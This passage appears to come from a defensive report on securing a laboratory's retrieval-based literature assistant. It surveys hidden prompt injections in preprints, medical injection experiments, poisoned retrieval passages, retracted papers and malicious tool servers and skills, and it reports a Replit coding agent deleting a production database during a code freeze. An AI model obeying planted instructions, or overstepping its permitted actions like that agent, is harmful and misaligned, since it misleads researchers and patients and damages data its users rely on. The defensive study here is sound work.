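Some researchers have used indirect injection to try to advance their careers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions in 17 preprints, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Most were requests for a favourable review from any AI reader, written in one to three sentences of white or very small type. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by handing their work to a chatbot. That defence would be more convincing if the instructions had been to insert something that would expose the reviewer, such as an odd word, rather than to praise the paper.

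The report shows that authors tried hiding instructions in their papers, but not that any paper was accepted as a result. Janis Keuper tested the effect later in 2025 by having a range of models write about a thousand reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Simple injections raised the share of favourable verdicts to as high as 100%. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without any injection, so hidden text could change few of their verdicts, and relying on them would have been a problem even if every author were honest.

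Such sentences stay in the file after the review is over, so an instruction aimed at a reviewer in 2025 can still affect the literature assistant's summary years later, even if nobody is attacking the laboratory. The student can easily check for hidden text with a program that turns each page into an image, reads the words off the image, and flags any document whose extracted text contains sentences missing from the images.

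### Injection in simulated medical consultations

The most detailed test in a specialised field comes from medicine. For *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues simulated conversations between a patient and a model. In each of their twelve scenarios, the attacker wanted the model to recommend something useless or dangerous, from taking red ginseng for diabetes to treating nausea in pregnancy with thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects.

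Each conversation had six turns. At the third, when the patient asked for treatment, a program added the attacker's text to the patient's message. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn. They ran every scenario three times on three small commercial models, with and without injection, for 216 conversations.

The injection succeeded in 102 of 108 conversations (94.4%), while 4 of the 108 control conversations produced the same kind of recommendation. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite followed the injected instructions every time. Claude 3 Haiku followed them in 30 of 36 conversations and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. The bad advice persisted in 75 of the 108 conversations two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

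The paper reports success rates of 91.7% for "extremely high" harm and 93.3% for "high" harm. Its table of scenarios implies that these figures are swapped, but the difference is too small to matter.

In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models, this time adding the text to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the added instruction in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. Five runs is very few, since a model that follows the instruction 55% of the time would still do so in all five runs about one time in twenty. Even a single success is alarming, though, because none of the three models recommended thalidomide in the control runs.

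It is less clear how far this carries over to documents. The attacker's text arrived as part of the patient's own message, which a model has good reason to trust more than a web page. The researchers assumed that a malicious browser extension or a compromised plug-in would insert the text. An extension that can rewrite the patient's question can probably also rewrite the answer on the screen, and then even a highly resistant model would not help. The high success rates are therefore a poor estimate of what a manipulated paper could do to the literature assistant.

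In five of the twelve scenarios, including thalidomide, the injected text relied on invented meta-analyses and guidelines. Much of its effect came from this false evidence, and a model that has learned to ignore commands in documents may still treat their claims as true.

### Rates for 2026 models

The best models, at least, have become much better at resisting instructions hidden in documents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, in scenarios where an agent used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, so attackers can reuse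 them against different targets.

The security company Gray Swan took part in that study and now publishes a running comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company keeps the tracker's test items private so that they don't end up in training data. The figures below give the share of cases in which at least one of up to 15 attacks worked. The first four are Anthropic's results on a Gray Swan test, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The others come from the tracker, as reported in late 2026 by iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and, for Kimi, by Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

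| Model | Developer | Compromised within 15 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia | 94.3% |

Small differences between the two groups mean little, because the test may have changed in between, but the gap between 2% and 94% is large enough to be meaningful. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse. A laboratory that hosts its own model to keep patient data in the building may therefore have to accept one that is much easier to manipulate with hidden instructions. Local hosting also protects the data only if the model's tools can't send it out.

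Schneier on Security also gives single-attempt rates of 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. If attempts were independent, the formula used earlier for leaked system prompts would predict about 3.0% and 7.2% within 15 attempts. The measured 15-attempt rates are lower, which suggests the successes cluster in certain scenarios. A builder whose task resembles one of those scenarios could face a much higher risk than the average.

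The success rate of these attacks depends about as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reports that, before Anthropic added its safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment and about 31% of the time in a browser. The safeguards cut the coding figure to 2.09%. For Opus 5, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. Even if those scenarios were representative of what browsers encounter, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

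Cross reports in Auton AI News, a minor outlet, that the newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's own tests. These tests aren't comparable with Gray Swan's.

These rates don't measure how likely the student is to be attacked, because that depends on whether anyone wants her laboratory's data. They may also understate what a patient attacker can do. Whoever manipulated the preprint can rent the same base model, test hundreds of versions of the hidden paragraph on it, and publish only the one that works.

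### What the defences cost

Trained resistance comes first because it requires almost nothing from the builder, who gets the benefit of years of a large company's work by choosing a good model. But developers can't simply keep adding examples of attacks to the training data. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes research in which training on more attacks made agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times.

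Builders can add filters that look for injections in the input or for suspicious output. Anthropic found that its improved safeguards for a browser agent cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. The main drawback is false alarms. If ten of the laboratory's 4,000 papers are manipulated, a filter that catches 90% of manipulated papers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones will flag nine manipulated papers and about forty honest ones, and the student has to read them all. Filters also do worse against attackers who adapt to them than against the fixed attacks that vendors often use to test them.

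In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) tried to measure security and usefulness on one scale. They work for Lakera, a company that sells defences against such attacks, and collected 279,000 attacks through an online game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. They define the value of a defence as *V* = (1 − λ)*Q* + λ*R*, where *Q* is the share of attackers who never succeed, *R* is the share of honest sessions that run without a block, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the builder gives to usefulness. A defence that blocks everything has a *Q* of 1 and an *R* of 0.

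Their more surprising result is that defensive instructions in the system prompt made answers to honest users worse even when the model refused nothing, for instance by making the answers shorter. *R* does not capture this harm, and a builder who counts only refusals would miss it. Narrowing the application's task, combining several unrelated defences and cutting off users after repeated suspicious messages all gave better trade-offs. However, the game covered only direct attacks, and cutting off users does not help when the attacker is the author of a PDF and the user is innocent.

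Every defence so far leaves some chance that the model follows the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the security foundation OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications. OWASP advises builders to assume that the model will follow an attacker and to limit what it can then do. David C passes on a rule for setting those limits, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. Strangers may not write in the laboratory's notebook, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either once it has read a stranger's web page. The rule is easy to enforce in code but quite inconvenient, because the assistant's job is to write up what it has just read.

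Human approval restores some of that convenience. The assistant drafts the notebook entry and the researcher clicks to accept it. This works for a few important actions a day, but someone who has to approve every page the assistant fetches will soon stop reading the addresses. Even an attentive person may not recognise a stolen result in a long string of letters and digits, so the approval screen should show in words what data will leave and where it will go.

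A stronger approach is to keep untrusted text away from decisions about actions altogether. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six such designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with serious consequences. In one design, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads anything from outside. In another, a model without tools reads the documents, and a second model, which controls the tools, can pass along the results but never sees them.

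CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented the same year, develops this idea furthest. Suppose the researcher asks for the dose from the newest trial of a drug to be added to her notebook. One model sees only her request and writes a short program that searches PubMed, takes the newest result, extracts the dose and writes it down. A second model, without tools, reads the abstract and supplies the dose. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against rules, such as a ban on putting anything from an internal document in a web address. Because the first model never sees the abstract, an instruction hidden there can't add a step to the program, though it can still change the dose.

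CaMeL completed 77% of a set of simulated office tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. A loss of seven percentage points seems reasonable in return for a guarantee, since every other defence only makes attacks less likely to succeed. But the guarantee covers only the rules someone has written, and writing them for a new application takes skill that a small team may not have. Some requests are also hard to plan in advance. If the researcher asks the assistant to follow up whatever looks promising in a paper's reference list, the next action has to depend on the text.

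CaMeL also does not keep the wrong dose out of the notebook. Separating text from actions protects the laboratory's data and tools, but the content of an answer still comes from documents that strangers wrote.

The laboratory has only fifteen users and one part-time builder, so it could use a rougher version of the same idea, with two separate assistants. One would read papers and the web but have no access to internal documents. The other would search the internal documents but have no outside connection. The student could set this up in a day or two, mostly by dividing the collection. Her colleagues would then have to compare their unpublished results with the literature themselves, which is probably what they most wanted the assistant to do.

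## False or outdated documents in the retrieval collection

The literature assistant repeats what it finds in its documents, so a paper that gives a wrong dose in ordinary, visible prose can put that dose in the researcher's notebook. Filters that look for injected commands will not catch the paper, because it contains no hidden instructions. The effect is the same if the paper was written honestly and the journal later withdrew it.

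### How one passage outranks another

The retrieval code ranks passages by the cosine between the question's vector *q* and each passage's vector *p*, *q·p* / (|*q*| |*p*|), and gives the model the top *k*. When the vectors have only a few dimensions, a reader can work out the ranking by hand.

The numbers in a real vector rarely have a plain meaning. But suppose a vector had only three numbers, measuring how much a text deals with the drug, the heart-muscle cells and the dose. A question about the drug's effect on the cells might get the vector (2, 2, 1), which has length 3.

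| Passage | Vector | Length | *q·p* | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage with a false dose | (6, 7, 6) | 11 | 32 | 0.97 |
| Sound study of the cells | (2, 6, 3) | 7 | 19 | 0.90 |
| Sound trial with the correct dose | (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 8 | 0.89 |

If *k* were 2, the model would receive the planted passage and the cell study but not the correct dose. The planted passage ranks first because its author wrote it to fit the question, while the sound papers were written to report other things.

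Many builders add a keyword search, or a second model that re-sorts the candidates. *SciRet* (2026) tested both on samples of 1,000 to 15,000 papers from CORD-19, a collection of coronavirus research. Combining keyword and vector search was more robust than using either alone, but a re-sorting model trained on web searches made the results less precise. Better relevance is little protection against a planted passage, which is designed to be relevant and probably contains the question's keywords. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that the model has no principled way to discount a passage once the code has selected it, because everything retrieved looks legitimate.

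### PoisonedRAG

The best-known attack of this kind is *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). For it to work, a planted text must rank among the top *k* results for the attacker's chosen question and then lead the model to the attacker's chosen answer. These requirements can conflict, since a bare copy of the question would rank very high but contain no answer. The researchers therefore joined two pieces of text, one to match the question and one, written by GPT-4, to present the false answer as fact. In the basic version, the attacker could not see the collection or query either the embedding model or the answering model.

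The researchers used three public collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, with 100 factual questions for each. They planted five false texts per question, and the retrieval code passed five texts to the model. With Google's PaLM 2 on the three collections, the false answer appeared for 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. The rate was at least 88% for all eight models they tried. Planted instructions, tested for comparison, succeeded less often than false texts on all three collections, partly because they ranked lower in the search results. On HotpotQA, one of the two collections drawn from Wikipedia, the false text succeeded every time without anything added to improve its ranking.

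Those models are obsolete, and the experiment's design favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five texts and the model received five, so usually almost all of them were planted. On Natural Questions, the other Wikipedia collection, the share was about 96%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. An attacker who posts one preprint among thousands of honest papers is in a weaker position than the attacker in the experiment.

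### One planted passage among sound ones

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, repeated the attack with one planted passage as well as five, mainly on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. They also questioned the scoring used by Zou and colleagues, who had counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. By that rule, one passage succeeded on 60 of 100 HotpotQA questions and five succeeded on 96. The attack did not cause all 60, because the paper's figures imply that at least 13 replies already contained the false answer before anyone planted a passage. When a second model judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer, the count for one passage fell to 35 on HotpotQA and was 42 on Natural Questions.

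So a single false passage still misled this model on more than a third of the questions. The researchers tried three defences. TrustRAG filters out suspicious passages and resolves conflicts between the rest, KeywordAgg combines keywords from answers based on separate passages, and a caution prompt adds a warning that some evidence may be unreliable. The table shows the share of replies that endorsed the false answer, excluding questions on which the judge was undecided.

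| Defence | HotpotQA, one planted | Natural Questions, one planted | HotpotQA, five planted | Natural Questions, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | 11–12% | 9% | 10–11% | 3% |
| KeywordAgg | 38% | 23% | 71% | 57% |
| Caution prompt | 66% | 64% | 93% | 91% |

A busy builder would try the caution prompt first, but it made the problem worse. Over all 100 questions, endorsement with one planted passage rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. Perhaps a small model told to distrust its evidence cannot tell which parts are unreliable.

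TrustRAG did much better, although the older scoring rule did not show this. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, the false answer appeared in 60 replies both with and without TrustRAG, because the filter seemed to have prevented 20 failures and introduced 20 others. The researchers read all 40 cases and confirmed 16 of the prevented failures but only six of the new ones. In the other 14 supposed new failures, the reply mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it. Even so, a builder who installs such a filter should check how it affects questions that nobody has attacked.

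Other defences look for unusual similarity scores among the retrieved passages. One such detector caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage but none that used five, presumably because a planted passage doesn't stand out when all its neighbours are planted too. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) summarises a broader benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences, in which combined defences outperformed single ones but still left some risk.

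None of these experiments used a leading commercial model from 2026, so the literature assistant's rates may be lower. However, training a model against prompt injection does not necessarily lower them.

### Retracted and fabricated papers

The laboratory almost certainly has bad papers in its collection already. A journal *retracts* a paper by withdrawing it after publication, usually because the results are unreliable or the authors cheated. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) suggests that a system citing broadly from PubMed would draw about 0.2% of its supporting citations from retracted work. At that rate, about eight of the laboratory's 4,000 papers would be retracted. These papers are unlikely to be spread evenly across subjects, because retractions concentrate in contested and fraud-prone ones. Stem-cell research has had retractions too, and *AI misuse of retracted literature* drew its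 93 test papers from 133 retraction records with "stem cell" in the title.

Large ready-made collections also contain false or outdated documents. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched peS2o, a public corpus of scientific papers, for 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022. The corpus contained about a third of them, and almost half of the retracted papers in health and biology. For 79% of a sample of matches, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. Retraction notices for 22% of the papers cited manipulated peer review or a *paper mill*, a business that sells fabricated articles. These figures need confirmation because Gracia sells knowledge tools to companies and an AI model did nearly all the reading and checking.

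A model can't be expected to recognise a retracted paper from its text. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models, without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention. The models declared 82% to 88% of them not retracted, often on the grounds that the text contained no sign of retraction. When given the full texts of three other papers whose titles began with "RETRACTED:", the models answered correctly in eight of nine cases.

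Two tests from mid-2025 found that many AI research assistants did not use retraction data well, even though they can look things up. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) asked free versions of nine tools five questions about each of 15 retracted papers. Two questions asked for an overview of the topic, one for a summary of the paper, and two about its retraction. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports a test with questions based on 21 retracted papers in medical imaging.

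| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Used without warning in overviews (of 15 papers) | Used without warning in MIT Technology Review's test (of 21 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | – |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | – |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | – |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | – |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | – |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| Ai2 ScholarQA | – | – | 17 |
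| Elicit | – | – | 5 |

None of the specialised research tools SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus handled any paper correctly throughout. The standard was strict, since a tool got no credit for calling a retracted paper "heavily criticized". Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that specialised tools rely on their own static databases, which may miss recent retractions.

The overview figures can also make a tool that searches badly look better than it is, because a tool can't misuse a paper it doesn't find. In the stem-cell test, DeepSeek based one of 93 answers on a retracted paper and ChatGPT-4o based 74 on one, but ChatGPT-4o was also the best at finding the paper in question.

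Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, data aggregators and Retraction Watch, which maintains a database of retractions by hand. When MIT Technology Review repeated its questions in August 2025, Consensus cited five retracted papers, down from 18. This is the best evidence that much of the problem lies in the collection rather than the base model.

### Superseded guidelines

An outdated clinical guideline is harder to catch than a retracted paper because nothing was wrong with it when it was published. The new edition usually repeats most of the old wording, so the two editions have almost the same vectors and the search does not rank the newer one higher. *SentryLine* (2026), which proposes a competing system, reports that existing retrieval tools treat each cancer guideline as fixed and cannot detect superseded recommendations. Even the assistant of the American Society of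 Clinical Oncology, which revises its guidelines on a rolling schedule, has this limitation.

The resulting error can be a wrong cancer stage or a treatment that doctors no longer recommend. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a confident explanation makes such errors harder to notice, because the model can support the old advice with evidence that was valid at the time. Diagnostic thresholds and approved drugs also differ between countries, and *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that models trained mostly on US medical text may default to US practice.

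Labelling passages with their date and status can greatly help a model choose the current version. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When each version was dated and marked as the original or the correction, those four chose correctly in 99% to 100% of cases, and the smallest model in 65%. The labels made the answer almost obvious, but a builder can use the same kind of labels. The student's code could add the date, edition and retraction status to the top of each passage before sending it to the model.

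### Leaks between users of a shared database

A retrieval collection can also expose text to the wrong reader. Hosting companies often keep many customers' passages in one vector database and tag each passage with its owner. If the code omits the tag check in even one type of search, a customer's question can retrieve another customer's text.

A correct permission check can still leak information if it runs after the search. Suppose the database ranks everyone's passages together, selects the best eight, and only then removes those the user isn't allowed to see. If she receives three, she knows that five passages close to her question belong to other people. By asking about one drug after another, she could work out which one a rival laboratory is studying. OWASP includes this kind of weakness in its 2026 list of risks and, according to SC Media, warns that attackers may infer information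 about other customers' documents even when authentication is in place. Someone who steals the vectors can learn more by converting guesses about the text into vectors and seeing which come closest to the stolen ones.

The remedy is to apply the user's permissions before ranking, or to give each customer a separate database, which costs more to run. Permissions also have to stay current. If the laboratory restricts a file on its own server but the retrieval database still holds a copy under the old rules, the assistant will keep quoting it. Access control does not protect users from a false paper that everyone is allowed to read.

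### What the student can check

Checking for retractions is the easiest protection. A short program could compare the identifiers of all 4,000 papers with a public database every week. In Gracia's random sample, the free catalogue OpenAlex had flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers. The program has to check the papers the laboratory already holds as well as new ones, because a PDF downloaded in 2024 doesn't change when the journal retracts the article two years later. Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, calls uploaded PDFs a blind spot for this reason.

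The check will miss copies without an identifier. Publishers also label their notices inconsistently, and Retraction Watch's cofounder told MIT Technology Review that even its database is not comprehensive. The larger gap is papers that should be retracted but haven't been. *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes studies that found thousands of papers with fake citations and other errors. A newly planted preprint would also pass the check.

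A provenance record lists where each passage came from, who added it and when. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes going further by linking every important claim in an answer to its evidence. Provenance wouldn't reveal that the planted preprint is false, because its record would be genuine. It does make cleanup much easier, because once a paper turns out to be false, the student can delete its passages and use the log to find everyone who received an answer based on it.

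Curation means deciding which documents enter the collection. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for the ATLAS particle physics experiment that draws on a controlled collection, and in collaborations of this kind most of the documentation is open only to members. Outsiders would find it hard to plant a false document, but an insider or an outdated manual could still mislead the assistant. A literature assistant can't exclude outsiders' documents, because its purpose is to report their work. The student could at least have a colleague approve each preprint, which is manageable at fifty papers a month but impractical if the assistant searches the open web.

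Checking whether sources agree fails when an attacker plants several passages, as KeywordAgg's results show. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) includes planted documents that corroborate one another among its test attacks. Honest papers can also make a result look better supported than it is, for example when six reviews repeat a finding from one retracted study. The student could reduce both problems by allowing only one passage per paper among the eight passages and by counting independent experiments instead of documents. Automatically discarding a passage that disagrees with the others is risky, because this would remove a sound new study that contradicts seven older ones as well as a planted preprint.

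## Add-on tools and skills from third parties

A planted preprint reaches the model only when a search selects it. The student has also installed two add-ons written by strangers, the PubMed server and the skill for evidence tables, and their text reaches the model more easily. The model receives the server's tool descriptions with every question, and the agent loads the skill to follow its instructions.

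### How servers and skills reach the model

An MCP server supplies a name, a list of inputs and a description in everyday language for each function it offers. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) divides the system into servers, the registries that list them, and *hosts*, the applications that connect them to a model. The host passes the descriptions to the model along with the user's question. In the literature assistant, the descriptions take up 900 tokens. The server's replies are also added to the sequence, so its publisher can put text in front of the model through both the descriptions and the replies. The descriptions are included even if the model never calls the tool.

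A skill's main file, SKILL.md, contains a short summary followed by full instructions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents load a skill in stages. The agent starts with only the summary, reads the instructions when a task seems to match, and runs any scripts it needs. This lets an agent keep many skills available without filling its input, but it also means that a bad skill can go unnoticed until a matching task comes up.

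Add-on tools and skills can both act with the user's permissions. A tool server on the user's own computer is a program that runs under her account and can reach her files and passwords. A remote server runs on its publisher's computer and can't open her files itself, but the text it sends can get the model to open them with another tool. A skill can use her permissions without including a program. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that installing a skill creates no new privileges and only lets its author direct an agent that already has them.

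The harm a malicious add-on can do depends on what the agent can access. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill gains complete control of the agent's identity, including its logged-in sessions. The literature assistant has little more than a web fetcher and a notebook, but a coding agent on a researcher's laptop may have access to her email, her data and the computing cluster.

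A scanner that looks for malicious code can check a skill's scripts but can miss a harmful instruction written in plain English, such as one telling the agent to send a file to a stranger. A clean scan of a remote server's public repository also proves little, because the server may run a different program, as the security company Ox Security explains in its article for The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). The same operation can also be harmless in one skill and suspicious in another. For example, a skill for deploying software needs network access, but a skill for processing documents probably doesn't (Ou, Deng and colleagues, *SKILLLITE*, 2026).

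Skills are also harder to investigate after an incident than MCP servers. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, which summarises a paper by the vendor Noma Security, explains that a log can record what an agent sent to a server and what came back. If an agent with several skills deletes a file, the log shows the deletion, but an investigator has to guess which sentence in the skills led to it.

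### Malicious descriptions and scripts

In *tool poisoning*, the publisher hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. The PubMed server's description could contain an instruction to add recent notebook entries to the search terms. A search that looked ordinary would then send out the laboratory's results. A fixed list of approved web addresses would not prevent this, because the server is on the list. The student can read the 900 tokens of description in five minutes, though, and should be suspicious of any sentence unrelated to the tool's job.

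A harmful script can be just as hard to notice. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real calculator skill whose script also connected to an attacker's server and gave the attacker full access to the user's machine. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated a GIF-making skill that downloaded and ran ransomware. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute such attacks to a *consent gap*, in which the user approves a skill once, based on its stated purpose, and the skill can then read files, download code and open connections without further approval.

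The ClawHavoc campaign relied on users' trust in installation instructions. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. In February 2026 the security company Koi reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of them used fake prerequisites (programs the skill supposedly needed) to install Atomic Stealer, which steals data from Macs. With this method, an attacker can leave the harmful program out of the skill's folder, so a scanner finds only an installation step like those in many legitimate skills.

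It is unclear how often attackers combine harmful code with instructions to the model. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found malicious code in all of its confirmed malicious skills and prompt injection in 91% of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues, however, found that stealing credentials through code and manipulating the agent through text tended to occur in different skills. One attacker was responsible for 54% of the malicious skills in this second study, which may have affected the result.

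### Changes after installation

According to Noma Security, a skill is usually a static file that changes only when the user updates it, whereas a host that always uses the latest version of a server fetches new code each time the agent loads. A careful review of a skill therefore stays valid for longer. But TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that attackers cloned skills and added code to steal credentials later. A static skill can also rely on software that changes. Pandey and colleagues found 2,871 skills that declare a dependency on other software, and 99% of them didn't specify an exact version for at least one dependency.

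Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry that had published more than one version by August 2026. About 51% had changed their description, software packages or web address, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, in which the wording or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. Most silent changes are probably harmless rewordings.

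A smaller group of 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but moved to different hosts. Kraishan expects most were routine moves, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so it will show no change if a publisher rewrites the text that the model reads.

Outsiders can also take over abandoned add-ons. Ox Security found that 2.3% of 5,095 server hostnames no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, and the new owner would receive requests from every agent still set up to use the old server. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports seven abandoned code repositories that an attacker could take over, affecting 121 skills, one of which had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

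Servers that become malicious through later changes may still be less common than those that are malicious from the start. In a second report, published in November 2026 and described by Infosecurity Magazine, Ox Security found that 82% of the MCP servers it flagged were already malicious in the first version it observed. Its observations began only in July, so some of these servers may have been harmless at first. If the figure is roughly right, checking a server before connecting it would help the student most. She can then save a copy of the tool descriptions and have the joining code stop if they change. This would catch a rewritten description but not a change in how a remote server behaves.

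### Honest tools with too much access

An add-on can cause harm even if its publisher means well. Help Net Security reports that a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. No attacker was involved. Broad access also increases the damage a prompt injection can do.

A skill's metadata can list tools that the agent may use without asking. This field looks like a list of permissions, but in at least one major agent every tool left off it remains available. Pandey and colleagues found that only 770 of 6,061 skills with readable metadata (12.7%) filled in the field. Of those, 59% left out something the skill could do, while 39% listed tools the skill didn't need, which removed confirmation prompts for no benefit. Skill developers can't use the field to declare access to passwords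 or other credentials.

Users can also grant more access than they intend. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* describes a test by Ox Security with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the old Haiku 3.5 model. A malicious server requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file and received it without another permission prompt. Anthropic replied that the option works as documented and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. A newer model might have refused the second request, but the permission would still have covered it.

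The student may have made a similar mistake in the notebook tool she wrote herself. If it uses her login, any of her fifteen colleagues can use the assistant to edit and delete everything she can, and instructions in any document the assistant reads can cause it to do the same. The tool only needs to add entries, so she should give it an account that can do nothing else.

### Rates from 0.2% to 47%

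Counts of bad skills vary by a factor of several hundred. The lowest figures are for skills confirmed as malicious, and the highest are for skills flagged by automatic warnings. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and Erichsen, 2026) presents a dataset for studying disagreement between scanners. ClawHub's own verdicts in that dataset include both kinds of finding.

| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
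|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026 | 31,132 from two indexes of public code | At least one risky pattern | 26.1% |
| | | A high-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | 98,380 from the same two indexes | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by running the skill and by hand | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills, nearly all from ClawHavoc | 341 (11.9%) |
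| Koi, 16 February 2026 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 824 (about 7.7%) |
| *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* | 3,984 on ClawHub | A critical issue | 13.4% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Three marketplaces | Warnings from the marketplaces' scanners | 6.0% to 46.8% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | Registry verdict "malicious" | 206 (0.3%) |
| | | Registry verdict "suspicious" | 25,504 (37.8%) |

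Some of the variation comes from differences between the populations studied. The two indexes, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, gather skills from public code repositories. ClawHub hosts the files itself, and 44% of its skills contain a script, compared with at most 16% in Holzbauer and colleagues' other sources. Koi also counted during a campaign against ClawHub, when the marketplace was new and a few hundred uploads made up a large share of its skills. Two weeks later the number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but their share had fallen because ClawHub was growing faster. Ou and colleagues cite a Cisco estimate that over 800 ClawHavoc skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub. That implies a total of about 4,000 skills, so the estimate may combine a new count with an old total.

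The studies that reported 26.1% and 0.16% used the same two indexes a month apart, so differences in population can't explain the gap. Errors in the detector behind the 26.1% figure don't explain it either. About 86.7% of the detector's warnings were correct, and it found 82.5% of the true cases. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the corrected share is 26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825, or about 27%.

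The researchers differed mainly in what they counted. Liu, Wang and colleagues use "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and access that could enable harm, and say that their method can't reliably separate the three. A skill counts as vulnerable if it doesn't specify which version of a piece of software to use. So do 67% of the skills for security testing, which are designed to probe other systems.

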